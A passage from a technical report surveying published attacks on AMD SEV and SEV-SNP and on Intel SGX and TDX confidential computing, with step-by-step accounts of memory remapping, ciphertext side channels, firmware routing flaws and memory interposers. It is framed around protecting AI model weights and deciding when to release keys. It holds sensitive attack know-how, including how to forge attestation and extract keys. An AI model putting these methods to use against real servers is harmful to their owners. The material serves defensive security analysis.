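*SEVered* (Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues, 2018) exploits the hypervisor's control over address translation. The attack needs only a virtual machine that offers a service to the outside world, such as a website.

1. The attacker requests a file from the website while the hypervisor records which pages the virtual machine uses.
2. The attacker repeats this several times and also requests other files. Pages that the virtual machine uses every time for the first file, but not for the others, probably contain that file.
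3. The hypervisor changes its page tables so that the file's guest address leads to a different page of the same virtual machine's memory.
4. The attacker requests the file again. The processor decrypts the substituted page with the virtual machine's own key, and the web server sends the contents over the network.

SEV's encryption does not prevent this, even though it depends on the data's physical address. The attack changes which page a guest address maps to but does not move the substituted page in physical memory, so that page still decrypts correctly.

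Morbitzer and colleagues carried out the attack on a first-generation EPYC 7251, and the virtual machine remained stable throughout. Even with other users making about 50 requests per second, they needed at most about 23 seconds to narrow the search to a few candidate pages on two common web servers. They then extracted all 2 GB of the virtual machine's memory, at 79.4 KB per second through a web server and 41.6 KB per second through a remote-login service. At the faster rate, 2 GB takes about seven hours.

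These speeds are for a file that fills a single 4 KB page, the slowest case, because each request for a larger file returns several stolen pages. At 79.4 KB per second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take nearly five months, so a key is again the easier target. In *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines*, Morbitzer, Huber and Horsch (2019) found keys, including those for encrypted disks, more quickly by watching the virtual machine's activity to work out where a key was likely to be and extracting only those areas of memory.

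SEV-ES does not stop SEVered, because the attack does not access the registers. Morbitzer and colleagues judged software repairs inadequate, because the virtual machine would have to keep checking all its own memory, which would probably make it intolerably slow. They concluded that AMD had to change SEV itself, either by adding full integrity and freshness protection like SGX's or, more cheaply, by tying each page's contents to its guest address.

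### SEVurity: moving encrypted blocks

The attack in *SEVurity* inserts new code into a virtual machine by rearranging memory that is already encrypted. SEV encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. To make identical data look different in different places, the processor mixes each block with a value called a tweak, which depends on the block's physical address. On the earliest chips, the processor encrypted a block *m* at address *p* as

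Enc(*m*, *p*) = AES(*m* ⊕ *T*(*p*)),

where *T*(*p*) is the tweak and ⊕ means combining two values bit by bit (XOR). If the hypervisor copies an encrypted block from address *q* to address *p*, the processor removes the wrong tweak when it decrypts the block. The result is

*m* ⊕ *T*(*q*) ⊕ *T*(*p*).

An attacker who knows the tweaks can predict this exactly, though it is gibberish to anyone else. The tweaks were the same for every virtual machine on a chip, so the hypervisor could calculate them in advance. In *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure!*, Du, Ying and colleagues (2017) had already exploited this in a simulation on a desktop chip, with the help of a web server in the victim's virtual machine.

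On other first-generation chips, AMD also applied the tweak a second time after encryption, so an attacker had to guess the tweaks instead of calculating them directly. But AMD had built them from 16-byte constants, each made of four bytes repeated four times. That left about four billion possibilities per constant, and Wilke and colleagues could find each constant in about half an hour.

The attacker also needs encrypted blocks whose contents are known. The Linux kernel provides many of them, because most customers run a standard version. With about 8 MB of known data, Wilke and colleagues could almost always find a block that would decrypt to the two bytes they wanted when moved. Two bytes are enough for a short processor instruction. The researchers used such instructions to build a small program inside the virtual machine that let them write any data they chose into its encrypted memory.

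The unoptimised attack took 0.62 seconds to set up and then wrote 211 bytes per second. A variant that exploited the hypervisor's responses to queries about processor features reached 427 KB per second, although a customer could block it by not letting the hypervisor handle those queries. These figures measure how fast an attacker can insert code. Once the code is running, it can copy private memory to a shared page as fast as the virtual machine can write. For a large model, this is much worse than SEVered or the SGX leaks, because the attacker could take the weights directly without having to look for a key.

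Wilke and colleagues confirmed their results with SEV-ES switched on. AMD told them that its Zen 2 design, used in second-generation EPYC chips, has tweaks that change at every boot and no longer repeat every four bytes. The researchers agreed that fully random tweaks would stop this method. AMD might have been able to improve the tweaks on some older chips, since two of the constants on a Ryzen desktop processor changed after the researchers updated its BIOS and operating system. But better tweaks would still not have enabled the chips to detect tampering. *SEVerity* (2021) describes a later attack that also injected code into SEV-ES virtual machines, and criticises earlier block-moving attacks for depending on knowledge of the tweaks.

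### How the Reverse Map Table stops SEVered

AMD published the design of SEV-SNP in January 2020, 20 months after SEVered and three months before *SEVurity*. Its main addition is the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the AMD Secure Processor. For a virtual machine's page, the entry also records the guest address where the page should appear and whether the virtual machine has accepted, or "validated", it there.

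The processor checks the table on every write to memory and whenever a SEV-SNP virtual machine reads one of its private pages. Only a page's owner may write to it. Software can change the table only through special instructions, which have their own rules.

Suppose a web page sits at guest address A, in real page X, and a secret sits at guest address B, in real page Y. A SEVered attack on a SEV-SNP machine would fail as follows.

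1. At startup, the virtual machine validates its memory. The table then links X to address A and Y to address B.
2. The attacker works out that the web page is at A. This step still succeeds, because SEV-SNP does not hide which pages a virtual machine uses.
3. The hypervisor changes its own page tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The attacker requests the web page. The processor follows A to Y and looks up Y in the Reverse Map Table, which gives B as the correct address. The addresses do not match, so the processor blocks the read.
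5. The hypervisor can use one of the special instructions to reassign Y to address A, but this automatically clears Y's validated mark. The next read from A causes an exception inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine has already validated A once, so its operating system can tell that the hypervisor has interfered, and can shut down.
6. The hypervisor might instead try to copy the encrypted secret from Y into X. The processor refuses, because X belongs to the virtual machine.

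The same rules stop the other attacks, because replaying a password page requires the remapping that fails in steps 4 and 5, and *SEVurity* requires the hypervisor to write to the virtual machine's pages.

Step 5 depends on software inside the virtual machine, which must never validate the same guest address twice. In its white paper, AMD suggests that the virtual machine validate all its memory at startup and refuse later requests. A lab can make sure its own image does this before sending a key.

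The table controls who may write to memory, but it does not check the data itself. Wilke and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP would not detect a block altered by another route. An attacker with an interposer on the memory connection can alter blocks this way, and AMD excludes that attack from its threat model.

Wilke and colleagues could not predict when SEV-SNP chips would arrive. Third-generation EPYC processors supported SEV-SNP the next year, but in August 2021 Singh still listed the Linux code for it as awaiting review. The table below compares the three versions.

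| Version | Design published | First EPYC generation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | 2016 | First (2017) | Registers, memory integrity and address translation |
| SEV-ES | February 2017 | First, though software support often began with the second | Memory integrity and address translation |
| SEV-SNP | January 2020 | Third (2021) | Physical tampering and patterns of page use |

AMD also changed its account of what the older versions were for. According to the SEV-SNP white paper, SEV and SEV-ES assume a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that may have bugs but does not try to attack its virtual machines. SEVered and *SEVurity* assume a malicious hypervisor, so they fall outside that description. But the 2016 design paper, as quoted by Hetzelt and Buhren, had included malware in the hypervisor among the threats SEV addressed. A customer who bought a first-generation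 server to guard against a dishonest host therefore got neither that protection nor a patch.

### Attestation keys that outlived the firmware fix

First-generation EPYC chips also had a design gap in attestation. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert found a flaw in how the AMD Secure Processor checked firmware signatures. They used it to run modified firmware and extracted the private attestation keys of three chips. AMD had already released corrected firmware, but it did not solve the problem.

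One design gap was that the chips accepted any firmware signed by AMD, however old. An operator could reinstall a vulnerable version on a patched machine and extract the machine's key. AMD told the researchers that it could make chips reject the key that had signed the old firmware. But they found no sign that it had done so in ten firmware images from five motherboard makers.

The other was that the attestation key depended only on a secret in the chip's fuses, so it stayed the same for the life of the chip. A key stolen before an update remained valid afterwards. The customer could require a minimum version of SEV, but the firmware reported and enforced that version, so modified firmware could report any version.

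Besides forging attestations, an attacker with one stolen key could read the memory of a virtual machine on a fully patched server. SEV lets an operator move a running virtual machine to another server, and the first server encrypts the memory so that only the second can read it. The attacker can use the stolen key to impersonate the second server and decrypt the memory. A customer could prevent this by forbidding such moves, but would lose a useful cloud feature.

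Buhren and colleagues reported the three extracted keys so that AMD could revoke their certificates, but they concluded that software alone could not fix the underlying problem. They proposed that future chips derive the attestation key from the fused secret and the firmware versions, as SEV-SNP now does with its versioned keys.

A lab should therefore refuse to release weights to a machine that offers only SEV or SEV-ES, however recent its firmware. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) describe these versions as widely considered insecure by design, and they did not test their new attack on them. The attack breaks SEV-SNP on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC chips.

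## AMD SEV-SNP flaws: firmware, microcode and Zen 5

SEV-SNP stopped the attacks that had defeated earlier versions of SEV, but researchers have since broken it on every processor design that supports it (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, used in AMD's third-, fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC chips). This time AMD could usually repair chips it had already sold, because most of the flaws involved firmware, microcode or settings that an update could lock. The main exception was a weakness in the memory encryption, for which AMD provided a general fix only in Zen 5.

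### Learning secrets from encrypted memory

SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private memory, but it originally let the hypervisor read the encrypted contents. As in earlier versions, the processor mixes each 16-byte block *m* with a tweak, *T*(*p*), that depends on its address *p*:

*C* = AES(*m* ⊕ *T*(*p*)) ⊕ *T*(*p*).

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted block is the same both times. This creates a ciphertext side channel, which lets an attacker learn secrets by watching how encrypted memory changes, without decrypting it.

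Suppose a program processes a private key one bit at a time and, to avoid revealing the bits through timing, writes to the same variable at every step. It writes a new value if the bit is 1 and rewrites the old value if the bit is 0. Both cases take the same time and use the same address, but the encrypted memory block holding the variable changes only when the bit is 1. A hypervisor that checks the block after each step can therefore read the key.

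CipherLeaks, an attack from 2021, applied this idea to the encrypted registers that the processor saves at every exit. The registers always go to the same place in memory, so the hypervisor can force exits and compare the saved blocks. The attack recovered private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though the library's code was written to resist timing attacks.

AMD's microcode fix for third-generation EPYC chips mixes a fresh random value into the saved registers at each exit, so equal values no longer produce the same ciphertext. The fix does not cover the rest of the virtual machine's memory. Protecting all of it this way would require storing a changing value for every block. Microcode can't redesign the encryption because circuits in the memory controller perform it.

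AMD left the remaining problem to programmers, who can, for example, mix a random value into sensitive data before each write or write the data to a new place each time. This would be a lot of work for a lab, because the operating system and every library that handles the lab's keys would need the same protections.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) cites two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used ciphertext side channels to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs. When a model runs on a protected GPU, most of the arithmetic happens outside the CPU's memory, so the key that decrypts the weights is the more likely target.

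*Heracles* (2025) gave the hypervisor more control over which encrypted data it could compare. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor move a virtual machine's encrypted pages, and the chip re-encrypts each page for its new address. This re-encryption is also deterministic, so an attacker can in principle move a secret to an address where the encrypted form of a guess is already known, and check whether the two encrypted forms match.

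Zen 5 offers a more general defence, an optional feature called ciphertext hiding that stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory. A lab can require it in the virtual machine's launch policy. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone with an interposer from reading the encrypted data on its way to the memory modules. On Zen 3 and Zen 4, a lab still depends on the programmers' precautions.

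### CacheWarp and StackWarp

CacheWarp, published in 2023, makes a virtual machine's writes disappear. A processor keeps recent writes in its cache and copies them to main memory later. An old instruction called INVD empties the cache without copying anything. The hypervisor could interrupt the virtual machine just after an important write, run INVD, and let the virtual machine continue with the old value. If the lost write recorded a failed password check, the program might let the attacker in.

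The Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory, did not prevent this because the hypervisor never wrote to the virtual machine's pages. AMD fixed the flaw with microcode on third-generation EPYC chips. AMD said it offered no fix for the first two generations because SEV and SEV-ES were never designed to protect the integrity of memory, not because microcode couldn't fix the flaw.

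StackWarp, published in January 2026, disturbs the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps intermediate results and records where to resume after each function. The stack pointer marks the top of the stack, and a circuit called the stack engine helps track it. An attacker using the other hyper-thread on the same core can rapidly switch this circuit on and off, which puts the pointer out of sync while the program keeps writing (Theobald, 2026, *StackWarp*). This let the researchers change a function's result or skip a password check, and they demonstrated attacks on a remote-login service, Linux's administrator command and RSA keys.

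The hypervisor toggled the stack engine through an undocumented configuration bit. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to inadequate access controls, which let the hypervisor set that bit. AMD fixed this on all three SEV-SNP generations and let operators choose between new microcode and new platform firmware. According to Theobald, operators can load the microcode without a restart. The attack needs hyper-threading, which a lab can forbid in its launch policy.

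AMD's advisory could mislead a lab in two ways. First, it rates the flaw as low severity on one version of the standard scale and medium on a newer one, while Theobald describes a complete takeover of the virtual machine. The ratings are low partly because the attacker needs administrator rights, but a server's operator already has those. Second, the advisory lists first- and second-generation EPYC chips as unaffected, while Theobald says the flaw exists from Zen 1 onwards. The older chips probably have the same weakness but don't support SEV-SNP, the protection that the attack breaks.

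Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) observe in *StackWarp* that earlier attacks had largely ignored the settings for this early stage of the processor. Other undocumented settings may therefore have had little scrutiny.

### A table that has to protect itself

The Reverse Map Table is too large to keep inside the chip, so AMD stores it in main memory. Some of its entries stop the hypervisor from writing to the table, but only after the AMD Secure Processor has filled them in. An attacker who controls these entries can rewrite all the others. Three attacks interfere with this setup.

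RMPocalypse affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. While the Secure Processor fills in the table, a temporary barrier at the memory controller blocks writes from the main cores. *RMPocalypse* (2025) explains that the barrier did not stop the hypervisor from preparing a write in a core's cache. After set-up, the chip removed the barrier and began checking new writes against the table. The prepared write was already in the cache, so neither protection applied to it. Changing 8 bytes was enough to compromise the whole table, and the attack worked every time. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had released fixes.

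### Fabricked: sending the table nowhere

Fabricked interferes with the route data takes through the chip. AMD builds its EPYC processors from several smaller pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card.

The Secure Processor sets the rules for main memory and locks them. The BIOS sets the rules for devices and then sends the Secure Processor a request to lock those too. SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as untrusted, but the Secure Processor never checked that the BIOS had made this request. Schlüter and colleagues changed the BIOS on an ASRock server board to skip the request, and SEV-SNP started as usual.

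The researchers found that the Infinity Fabric checked the Secure Processor's requests against the device rules first, even when the requests were for the important data it keeps in main memory. Otherwise, changing the device rules would have been harmless. The researchers added a device rule that covered the table's addresses and pointed it at an address range with no device. The Secure Processor's writes to the table were lost, but it still reported success, and the hypervisor's own version of the table stayed in memory.

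The researchers then attacked the page of records that the Secure Processor keeps for each virtual machine. One bit shows whether the owner allows debugging. When that bit is on, the hypervisor can have the Secure Processor decrypt any of the virtual machine's memory. The page is encrypted but has no check for tampering, so replacing an encrypted block produces random data, which turns the debug bit on about half the time. Over 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 tries on average and took about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine could not detect the failed tries.

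A normal attestation check would not have protected the lab, because the attacker could wait until it was over to turn on debugging. The researchers could also forge the check. The same page holds the fingerprint of the virtual machine's starting image, and they replaced a malicious machine's fingerprint with that of a harmless one. The Secure Processor then signed a report describing the wrong software.

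Schlüter and colleagues identified two root causes. The missing check on the lock was a firmware mistake that AMD could fix. The order of the routing rules might be a hardware bug, intended behaviour or the result of a signal getting lost on the way, and the researchers could not tell whether changing it would require a new generation of processors.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as a missing lock check and lists new platform firmware, but no microcode, for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. A lock alone would not be enough, because a malicious BIOS could add the false rule before the lock takes effect. Schlüter and colleagues therefore recommend that the Secure Processor also rebuild its own map of memory after locking the rules. Its existing checks can then detect a device rule that covers the table, so the attack fails even if the order of the rules stays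 the same. The advisory's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", so a lab that read only that part could miss the fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

### Mior: a graphics card that returns the right answers

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes another way to misdirect accesses to the table, which worked despite AMD's newest protections. The attack sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, whereas Fabricked discarded the writes.

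1. The operator installs a modified BIOS that leaves the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked.

2. As SEV-SNP starts, the Secure Processor's requests for part of the table go to a graphics card instead of main memory.

3. The Secure Processor writes its entries to the card. The researchers believe it then reads them back to check them. The card can return the expected values, so start-up finishes without an error.

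4. In main memory, part of the table is still uninitialised, including the entry that should protect the table. The hypervisor can now change the protections on other pages.

5. The hypervisor turns on debugging for a virtual machine that forbids it and asks the Secure Processor to read and write that machine's memory.

This worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's fingerprint into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless image.

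Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on. That feature closes one side channel by stopping the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not protect against an attacker who can misuse the chip's own commands to make the Secure Processor decrypt that memory.

The researchers ran Mior on only one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but did not test them, because they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 machine whose BIOS they could change.

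Whether the attack is realistic depends on who runs the server. Schlüter and colleagues note that some motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by their manufacturer. A customer with an ordinary server might struggle to get around that, but large cloud companies often have their own boards. SEV-SNP is not connected to this protection, so a lab cannot use its attestation to check whether a board has it. The attack's need for a graphics card is no obstacle, since AI servers contain many.

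AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, a separate flaw, so a lab that had required that fix would still have been exposed. AMD's repair for Mior again did not need new chips. The company lists SEV firmware from August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December.

### Staleus: attacking the same processor later

Staleus also tricks the Secure Processor, but without interfering with the table's setup. It needs no modified BIOS, and the hypervisor can start the attack at any time.

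The main cores' caches often hold newer data than main memory. When the Secure Processor reads or writes memory, the hardware normally checks those caches so that every part of the chip works with the same data. *Staleus* found that the hypervisor could turn this check off for the Secure Processor by changing a setting.

The attacker starts a virtual machine with debugging allowed and saves that machine's encrypted page of records. Later, while the lab's virtual machine is running, the hypervisor puts the saved copy in a core's cache and has the Secure Processor create a new page of records at the same address. The Secure Processor writes the new page to main memory without checking the cache, and the cached copy then overwrites it. The copy decrypts correctly because its address has not changed, so the hypervisor now has a page that lets it debug the lab's machine.

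Like CacheWarp, Staleus can make a virtual machine's writes disappear. Schlüter and Shinde used it to drop random numbers that Linux had just generated for a program, leaving the program with whatever had been in memory before. Programs often make their encryption keys from such numbers.

The researchers confirmed the flaw on one Zen 4 chip and one Zen 5 chip, and the attack worked every time. AMD accepted that the attack was within SEV-SNP's threat model and issued an advisory.

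### Skyfall: gaps in an earlier fix

In July 2025, AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that can leak data through instruction timing. Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits gaps in the fixes, much as CacheOut did with Intel's fixes.

The L1 cache can keep an item in any of several places, called ways. To save time, the processor predicts the right way from a short hash of the item's address and checks the full address afterwards. If two addresses share a hash, the processor may briefly use the wrong item. Earlier attacks used hashes of virtual addresses, which are the addresses that programs work with. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also makes these hashes from physical addresses and from addresses internal to the chip. An attacker could therefore reach data that has no virtual address in the attacker's own program.

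The hypervisor gets a virtual machine's registers into the cache by deliberately making the machine fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state, which it leaves in the cache without the usual clean-up. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way.

The researchers had made the key easier to find by changing the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step, an existing technique for advancing a virtual machine in tiny steps, until the key appears. That is plausible but harder than what they demonstrated. Skyfall also recovered decrypted copies of AMD's microcode updates, which could help researchers and attackers look for more flaws. AMD's fix combines microcode with platform firmware.

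### Why updates could reach most of the flaws

AMD could repair most of these flaws because programmable parts of the chip do the set-up. The Secure Processor runs replaceable firmware that fills in the ownership table and checks the machine's configuration. If the firmware relies too much on the BIOS, AMD can add a check. For StackWarp, AMD could block the hypervisor's access to the setting without changing the stack engine's circuits. The first SEV had no ownership table, so new firmware couldn't fix it and customers had to buy new chips.

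But an update that blocks one route to the table may leave another open. The researchers group Fabricked, Staleus and a third attack, BreakFAST, as "interconnect corruption attacks", and each has a different root cause. Mior described another flaw within months. A lab using Zen 5 should expect more such flaws and choose operators who install firmware quickly.

The smaller number of published attacks of this kind on Intel TDX is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. AMD publishes source code for some of its firmware, which helped Schlüter and colleagues find Fabricked. They also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. A Google review of TDX found no weakness to a malicious BIOS, though the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

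A lab can still enforce AMD's fixes, even though several of these attacks forge attestation reports. The attacks forge the fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, but the key that signs the report depends on the version numbers of the chip's firmware. The table below gives AMD's minimum values for two of the flaws in hexadecimal (base 16, which also uses the letters A to F as digits).

| Processor line | StackWarp: minimum microcode version | Fabricked: minimum SEV-SNP firmware version |
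|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | DE for Milan, 47 for Milan-X | 1D, plus a separate mitigation bit |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | 56 for Genoa, 51 for Genoa-X, 1B for Bergamo | 1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 51 for Turin, 4E for Turin Dense | 05 |

The microcode minimum differs between chips sold under the same series number. If a lab applied Milan-X's minimum of 47 to every EPYC 7003 server, it would accept an ordinary Milan chip at version 50, which still has the flaw. The verifier therefore has to identify the exact chip before it compares versions. On Milan, even a correct version check does not stop an attacker who has extracted the chip's root secret, as Shen and Qin did.

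## Judging whether the vendor will fix it at all

AMD repaired most of the SEV-SNP flaws because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. If an attack falls outside the product's threat model, the vendor has made no such commitment and may never repair the flaw. So once a lab knows which layer a flaw is in, it should read the threat model before estimating how long a repair will take.

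The clearest examples are Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, four attacks from 2025 and 2026. All four place an interposer between the processor and its memory, and they work because Intel and AMD left out protections so that their TEEs could cover a whole server's memory.

### How server memory lost freshness

The original SGX protected a small area of memory against reading, tampering and replay, which means putting old data back. It used a tree of counters:

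1. Every block of enclave memory has a counter that goes up with each write. The processor uses the counter when it encrypts the block and when it computes a check value for it.
2. The counters are in main memory too, where an attacker could restore old ones. Higher-level counters therefore protect groups of lower ones, and the top level stays inside the processor.
3. When the processor reads a block, it checks the counters up the tree. An old block fails because its counter has changed since, and the attacker cannot reset the counters inside the chip.

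*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), explains why the company gave this up on larger servers. Intel first published the paper in March 2021. Doubling the on-chip counters only doubles the protected memory. Adding a level to the tree multiplies it by eight, but the processor may then need another memory access to check a block.

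*SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a TEE that scales better, puts the practical limit for the old enclaves at 256 MB. Server SGX was meant to reach 1 TB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*. That is 4,096 times as much memory, so the tree would need four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096). If each block of counters covers eight blocks of the same size below it, the tree adds up to

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

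of the data it protects, or about 146 GB for 1 TB.

Intel dropped the counter tree from server SGX but kept encryption, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. TDX and SEV-SNP don't guarantee freshness against physical attacks either, though AMD's SEV never had a counter tree.

Access rules provide some of the same protection as the tree. AMD uses the Reverse Map Table to stop a hypervisor from saving an encrypted page and restoring it later. Intel's server chips mark each protected line of memory and return a fixed dummy value when other software tries to read it. But these rules cover only requests that go through the processor, so they don't stop an interposer, which acts on traffic after it has left the processor.

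Losing the counters also made Intel's encryption deterministic, the weakness behind SEV-SNP's ciphertext side channel. With a counter *n*, the encrypted form of data *m* at address *p* was Enc(*m*, *p*, *n*), which changed at every write, but without the counter it is Enc(*m*, *p*). In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) compares this to a codebook. An attacker who sees enough traffic can build a separate codebook for each 16-byte block of memory.

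### What it would cost to restore

No update can put the counters back. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine on current processors.

Programmers can mix in random data, as on SEV-SNP, but Intel warns that doing this once only makes the codebook larger. A program that uses new random data at every write has to store that data, and Intel dropped the counters because they also needed storage.

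TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode restores some protection against tampering. It stores a 28-bit check code with each 64-byte line of memory, in space otherwise used for error correction. This adds no memory traffic, but it makes the server less able to recover from ordinary memory faults. It also doesn't provide freshness, because an old line still matches its old check code.

Full protection would therefore take a new memory controller, plus the storage and memory traffic that the counters need. Even then, an attacker watching the connection could see which parts of memory an enclave uses, because addresses travel unencrypted, as Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*.

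### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM uses an interposer to change where memory requests go. At startup, the processor's firmware checks for aliases, two addresses that lead to the same physical memory. The interposer behaves normally during this check and creates an alias afterwards. It cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where several of the researchers work.

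On Intel servers, the attack could read and write the unencrypted contents of SGX enclaves. Johnson and colleagues had described the underlying weakness four years earlier. All enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so a malicious enclave can read another enclave's memory through an alias. They wrote that no hardware could detect such an alias while the machine was running, so Intel relied on a check at startup.

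On AMD servers, the attack bypassed the firmware fixes for BadRAM, an aliasing attack from December 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the newer attack could put a backdoor into a confidential virtual machine without raising suspicion.

WireTap records encrypted traffic without altering it and uses the codebook weakness to work out the data. The researchers used it to extract SGX attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine SGX one. In a statement carried by The Hacker News (2025), they described WireTap as mainly an attack on secrecy and Battering RAM as mainly an attack on integrity. Both attacks worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

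### TEE.fail: the codebook attack on DDR5

TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The interposer could observe only one memory channel, while TDX and SGX require at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels. The researchers worked out how addresses map to modules and changed the operating system to send the data they wanted to the channel they were watching. They also forced the data out of the processor's caches so that it would cross the connection to memory.

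Their main target was the Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To sign a message, it picks a secret random number *k* and processes it a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the enclave filled the table, then watched which entries it read back. This revealed *k*. In the ECDSA signature scheme, anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from a single signature:

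*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *q*),

where *r* and *s* make up the signature, *h* is a hash of the message, and *q* is a public constant.

The machine was fully patched and had Intel's "UpToDate" status. With the machine's key, the researchers could sign false SGX and TDX attestations on any computer, and could also undermine attestation for Nvidia GPUs.

TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5, even with ciphertext hiding on. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

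### DDRop: what failed in each TDX mode

DDRop makes writes to memory disappear. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, list parts costing $159 per device for a batch of ten, not counting development and assembly. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down. After that, the attacker works entirely through software. On TDX, the attack has four stages:

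1. The attacker leaves prepared encrypted data in a page of memory that TDX will later use.
2. The TDX module takes over the page for a protected page table and tries to fill it with empty entries.
3. The interposer introduces an error into the write command, so the memory module discards it. It also blocks the module's error signal, and the processor never learns that the write failed.
4. The attacker's prepared data is still there and decrypts into working page-table entries. These let the attacker's own confidential virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

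The attacker's next step depends on the TDX mode. In logical integrity mode, which De Meulemeester and colleagues describe as the default, the attacker can corrupt another virtual machine's control records. As in the Fabricked attack on AMD, each try has a 50% chance of turning on debugging. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's unencrypted memory and restore the original records. The victim keeps running, and its attestation doesn't change.

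In cryptographic integrity mode, the check codes block tampering between virtual machines that use different keys. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers showed memory reading and debug switching only in the default mode. But in integrity mode, the attacker's own virtual machine uses one key for both its memory and its records, so it can still overwrite its own launch fingerprint. A machine running a backdoor can then pass attestation as the lab's approved software.

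The stronger mode would therefore help protect a model that is already running, but it would not protect the next key release. A lab that sent its decryption key to the forged machine would lose the model even with the stronger mode on.

Intel's documents make it hard to know which mode to expect. In its white paper on TDX, Intel calls cryptographic integrity the default, but the DDRop researchers say it isn't. According to the white paper, the machine's certificates show which mode is on, so a lab should check them.

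### What the vendors had promised

Intel, AMD and Arm responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks were out of scope. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025, citing a table in its SEV-SNP white paper. Intel wrote the same day, in a statement titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new research did not change its earlier position. Intel had also treated physical tampering as out of scope in 2020, when it declined to fix VoltPillager.

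Many customers had reason to expect protection against physical attacks. Singh's 2021 AMD presentation, *SEV-SNP Overview*, recommends SEV-SNP for any scenario where the customer can't trust the hosting environment. According to the Linux kernel documentation, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks". A news article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, a security specialist with over 30 years of experience, told the article's reporter he was surprised that physical access was out of scope "when it's the entire point".

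The table below compares Intel's statements about physical attacks on memory. The TDX white paper has no clear date, but it lists moving a running virtual machine between servers as a future feature, so Intel probably wrote it early in the product's life. The last two columns come from Intel's technical paper on memory protection, which first appeared in November 2025, within weeks of TEE.fail.

| Does it protect against | Original SGX | Server SGX (2021) | TDX white paper | TDX, logical integrity (2026) | TDX, cryptographic integrity (2026) |
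|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets | Yes | Only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Altering memory | Yes | No | Some attacks | No | Partly |
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | Not within one virtual machine | No | No |

One reading is that Intel and AMD had stated these limits all along. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues excluded physical tampering and replay from the attacks server SGX protects against, and warned that its encryption would not hold against someone who watched the data change. Those limits cover Battering RAM and WireTap. Intel also wrote in the TDX white paper that TDX does not defend against physical replay, which DDRop uses to make the processor accept old data. AMD's table dates from January 2020.

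The other reading is that Intel narrowed its promise for TDX after researchers broke it. The white paper describes an attacker who works for the cloud company and connects to the memory, as in TEE.fail. It claims some defence against active attacks, including altering and aliasing memory, and its summary table lists hardware attacks that extract unencrypted data as prevented. The 2025 paper downgraded that to partial protection, which applies only if the attacker sees the data once, the same condition that Johnson and colleagues had attached to server SGX.

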